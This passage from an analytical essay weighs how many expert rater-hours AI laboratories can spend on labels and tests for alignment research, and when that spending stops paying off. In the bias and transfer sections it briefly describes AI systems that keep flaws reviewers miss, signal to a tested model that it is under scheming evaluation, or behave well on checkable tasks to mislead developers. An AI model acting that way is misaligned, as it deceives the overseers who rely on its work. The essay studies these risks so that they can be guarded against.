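No change to the supply in this table makes the paper reward model feasible within a year. Even with 1,500 people in the field, it would need twice the annual supply. Cutting each review to two hours, or using one reviewer per paper instead of three, would reduce the requirement to 167% of the annual supply. Doing both would reduce it to 56%, but the laboratory would then be training on a single, hurried review of each paper, and two reviewers' scores for the same conference paper correlate at only about 0.29. It may be better to keep three six-hour reviews per paper and rate 1,000 papers, which would use exactly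 one year's supply and leave nothing for the other two projects.

### When to stop rating

Even if a team has enough hours for a project, it should rate only while another hour of rating improves the resulting research by more than the value of the research it displaces. The team should make this comparison for each additional hour, because an average over the whole project can hide the point at which rating should have stopped.

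Consider a laboratory whose AI agents produce research worth $20 million a year. Suppose that each doubling of the number of labels helps its reward model choose better proposals and makes that research worth 5% more, or $1 million. Both figures are invented, but the diminishing return resembles the one Tong and colleagues found with citation data. If the laboratory already has n labels, the next one adds about:

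value of the next label = $1,000,000 / (n × 0.693)

The 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, which converts the gain per doubling into a gain per label. If each label takes an hour and each hour displaces $556 of research, the laboratory breaks even when:

n = $1,000,000 / (0.693 × $556) = about 2,600 labels

Labeling should stop at 2,500 labels because the next doubling would displace research worth more than the gain. Going from 1,250 labels to 2,500 gains $1 million and displaces $695,000 of research. Going from 2,500 to 5,000 also gains $1 million but displaces $1.39 million, and going from 5,000 to 10,000 would displace $2.78 million for the same gain.

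If the laboratory counts only the $150 an hour it pays, it will keep buying labels until it has about 9,600, because each one will seem worth the money. The additional 7,000 labels add about $1.9 million of value but displace research worth $3.9 million.

Collecting the full 10,000 labels is worthwhile only if an hour of rating displaces less than about $144 of research. Evening raters could meet that condition, since the earlier estimate for them was about $110 an hour. At that rate, the laboratory could justify collecting up to 13,000 labels.

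A much larger laboratory could use all the available rater-hours before it reaches break-even. If its agents' research is worth $200 million a year, each doubling of the number of labels adds $10 million, and the laboratory would break even at about 26,000 labels. The field can supply only 18,000 hours. At that limit, one more hour would be worth about $800 to the laboratory (the shadow price of a rater-hour) and would displace $556 of research.

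### The objection that approval is not correctness

These calculations assume that each rating is noisy evidence of quality, so more ratings give a better answer. Bowkis and colleagues dispute this for "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", where the criteria are unclear and human judgment is systematically flawed. People do some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as recognising a bus in a photograph, even though the criteria are hard to write down. Working out what a laboratory's honesty test shows about a model's behaviour after deployment is much harder, and experts may all get it wrong in the same way.

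A simple model shows what this does to a budget. If raters share a bias and also make independent random errors, the typical error in their average score is:

typical error = √(shared bias² + random error² / number of ratings)

If every rater overrates a certain kind of proposal by 10 points out of 100, and each rating also has a random error of about 20 points, the average of four ratings has a typical error of 14.1 points. The average of 100 ratings has a typical error of 10.2. The 100 ratings cost 25 times as much as the four and remove about four points of error, and adding more ratings cannot bring the error below 10.

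Training on the ratings can make matters worse, because an AI that learns to produce research people approve of will tend to lose the mistakes that reviewers notice and keep the ones they miss. Some of those mistakes may be unlike any a human researcher would make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent giving a file a name that reveals to the model under test that it is being tested for scheming, and a reviewer might never think to check the file name. Bowkis and colleagues also expect future alignment research to include arguments that no human can follow, and rater-hours would be little help with those.

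Raters who judge one paper at a time could also give many papers high marks without noticing that they all rest on the same mistaken assumption. This matters when a laboratory combines the papers to decide whether a model is safe. Suppose ten papers all conclude that it is, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rest on the same assumption, the chance could be as high as 10%.

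Most sciences recover from shared mistakes because later experiments expose them. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment may not have time to correct its mistakes this way, since an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

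Bowkis and colleagues' argument is strongest against using ratings as a training signal, because a larger budget buys more ratings with the same errors. It is weaker as a prediction that laboratories will be badly misled. A laboratory that expects hidden errors in AI-written research can give that research less weight, and would then lose productivity rather than become falsely confident. They rely on general reasoning and historical examples, and don't measure how often alignment experts make the same mistake. But they do consider the obvious improvements to a rating panel, including careful selection of judges and structured discussion, and think these probably won't be enough.

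### Using a small expert set to test other signals

One reply is to train on something cheaper than expert labels and save the experts for checking whether the training worked. Baig and colleagues describe this as TASTE's most immediate use. They also expect measuring models' judgment of safety research to keep requiring human data.

*Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* uses this approach. The training signal was how well a proposal matched papers that appeared later, so nobody had to rate the training examples. Experts then compared the trained model's proposals with those of a model that had only been prompted, and they more often preferred the trained model's for soundness, excitement and overall quality. A modest amount of expert time provided some independent evidence for a signal that could score any number of proposals.

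*IdeaTaste* (2026) uses a similar signal on a much larger scale. It compares proposals that models write from the literature available in 2025 with what researchers in the same areas published in 2026. The experiments covered more than 90,000 proposals, which would have taken experts 45,000 hours to read at half an hour each. The automatic scores showed that models find the right topics but rarely propose the concrete approaches that researchers later pursue. In a blinded review, experts likewise rated the AI proposals furthest behind on expected success and closest on presentation.

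This agreement is encouraging, but the experts and the published papers come from the same research communities. Reviewers gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. *IdeaTaste* takes this as a sign that the ideas were weak rather than overlooked, which is probably right for most of them. But if a whole field shares a blind spot, a proposal that points it out will match no published paper, and reviewers will rate it low.

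Expert tests can take little time. In Gong and colleagues' study, 48 journal editors and other senior academics gave 384 ratings of pitches. They took a median of about 15 minutes each, or roughly 12 hours in total. That is less than two minutes per pitch, so the ratings reflect first impressions more than considered judgment.

Experts can also do research instead of judging it. For *TasteVal*, 24 researchers attempted the same problems as the AI systems, with the same computing budget and the same AI model writing the code. The organisers first paid each researcher to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours, or 96 to 384 hours in total. A script scores the results, which avoids the objection, but only for research with a measurable outcome.

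The full test set in the main example would displace $595,000 of research at $556 an hour. Suppose the laboratory is choosing between two training methods, and the better one would make its agents' research worth $2 million more. Without a test, the laboratory picks the better method half the time. If the test raises that to 90%, it is worth 0.4 × $2 million = $800,000, which is more than the research it displaces, so the laboratory should pay for it. The test should include some items with known answers, such as reports with planted errors or proposals whose results came in after the models' training data ended, because if it contained only expert opinions, a training method would score better for reproducing the experts' mistakes.

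### Whether skill carries over from checkable tasks

The other reply is that a model may learn good judgment from tasks people can check and apply it to tasks they can't. In Bowkis and colleagues' example, a developer trains a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will also get better at designing experiments that reveal dishonesty. They point out that if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the model learns to predict the wrong thing, and that if nobody can judge the new experiments, nobody can tell whether the training worked.

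Carlsmith suggests studying this in steps. A developer that can check problems at two levels of difficulty can train a model on the easier level and test it on the harder one. If the skill carries over, that is some evidence that it will also carry over to problems nobody can check. The evidence would be much weaker if the model deliberately behaved well on checkable problems to mislead its developers.

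Current results are mixed. Cooper and colleagues found that scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and the AI companies presumably didn't train most of those models on ratings of philosophical arguments. But Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance on TASTE, although both are among the best models at general agentic tasks. With a margin of about ten points, the test could miss a modest improvement. Judging an argument also differs from predicting which project a researcher would prefer, and general ability may carry over to one more readily than to the other.

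### Where Carlsmith thinks evaluation is feasible

Carlsmith is more optimistic than Bowkis and colleagues about much of this work. He classifies research by how people can evaluate it. They judge what he calls "number-go-up" research by whether a clear measurement improved, such as how often a model flatters its users. They judge normal science by whether an experiment was sound, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts. Conceptual research includes threat models, theories of agency and overall safety strategies.

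He thinks humanity has a good record of evaluating normal science, and that alignment experiments have an advantage over those in biology or physics. Researchers can examine a model's behaviour and internals directly, and can repeat an experiment as fast as a computer can run it. Conceptual work worries him more, but he notes that philosophers often agree on whether an argument is good even when they disagree about its conclusion. The Redwood team rates critiques for the same reason.

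Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues mostly about empirical work. They argue that judgment calls inside ordinary experiments could mislead a whole research programme. He is cautiously optimistic that developers can build AI systems as good at alignment research as top human experts mainly by doing more experiments like today's. He accepts that combining the results into a case that such a system is safe is still partly conceptual work.

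He also explains why a reviewer might need more time for an AI-written paper than for a colleague's. She usually has good reason to think her colleague was trying to produce good research, which adds to what she learns from reading the paper. But she may not know whether an AI was trying to produce good research or only to earn a high score. Evidence about how the developer trained the AI, or about its internal reasoning, could therefore save some rater-hours.

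This suggests spending few expert hours on research whose results are clearly measurable, such as the fixes that Chen and colleagues scored with benchmarks. Experts could more usefully check whether the benchmarks are sound and whether the improvements last. Anthropic says the researchers didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

Conceptual work needs experts more, but their verdicts are also least reliable there. Carlsmith would first use automated experiments to improve those verdicts. For instance, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI help lets those people find them. Until methods like this work, it seems better for conceptual researchers to spend a few hundred hours on a careful test set than thousands of hours on training labels.

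### Signs that a plan is failing

Agreement near chance is the clearest warning sign, so a team should have two people independently rate some of the same pairs from the first week. With 400 such pairs, chance alone could easily produce an agreement rate between about 45% and 55%. If the observed rate falls in that range after the team has clarified the rubric and matched raters to their specialities, buying the remaining 9,600 labels is hard to justify.

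Falling time per item is harder to interpret, because a project can look ahead of schedule either when raters get faster with practice or when they start skimming. The team can check which is happening by planting errors in the items. If reading time halves and raters still find as many of the errors, they have probably become more efficient, but if they find only half as many, the team is paying for worse ratings.

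Sometimes the buyer causes the problem. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert whose client, a leading AI laboratory, drastically cut the time allowed for each task. She wasn't paid for any task that ran over, and the number of people on the project tripled. This is one anonymous worker's account, and she wasn't rating research. But anyone rating alignment papers under such rules would have a strong reason to approve a plausible paper without checking it.

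The best raters may also leave first, because they usually have the most valuable other work. Suppose a panel has ten people who pick the better proposal 80% of the time and ten who do so 65% of the time. If five of the better raters leave and the team replaces them with five who are right 65% of the time, the panel produces as many labels as before, but by the earlier formula for converting noisy labels into perfect ones, those labels are worth about 30% less. The team should therefore track who leaves as well as how many, and ask them why. A good rater who finds the work dull might stay for harder items or fewer hours, but one who has an experiment to run should probably leave to do it.

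During training, the team should also watch for over-optimisation. More labels on the latest outputs may fix it for a while. If each new batch of labels helps for less time than the last, the reward model may have learned a bias that the raters share, which further batches will probably not remove.

Falling demand for raters can be a good sign. Al Bayan reports that a speech and language consultant working with Mercor found the model relying less on her expertise after a few weeks of corrections. If alignment experts rarely change a model's verdicts, even on planted errors and finished projects, the team can stop paying for labels and let the experts return to research. But the experts may just have started to trust the model if their changes are rare only on ordinary proposals.
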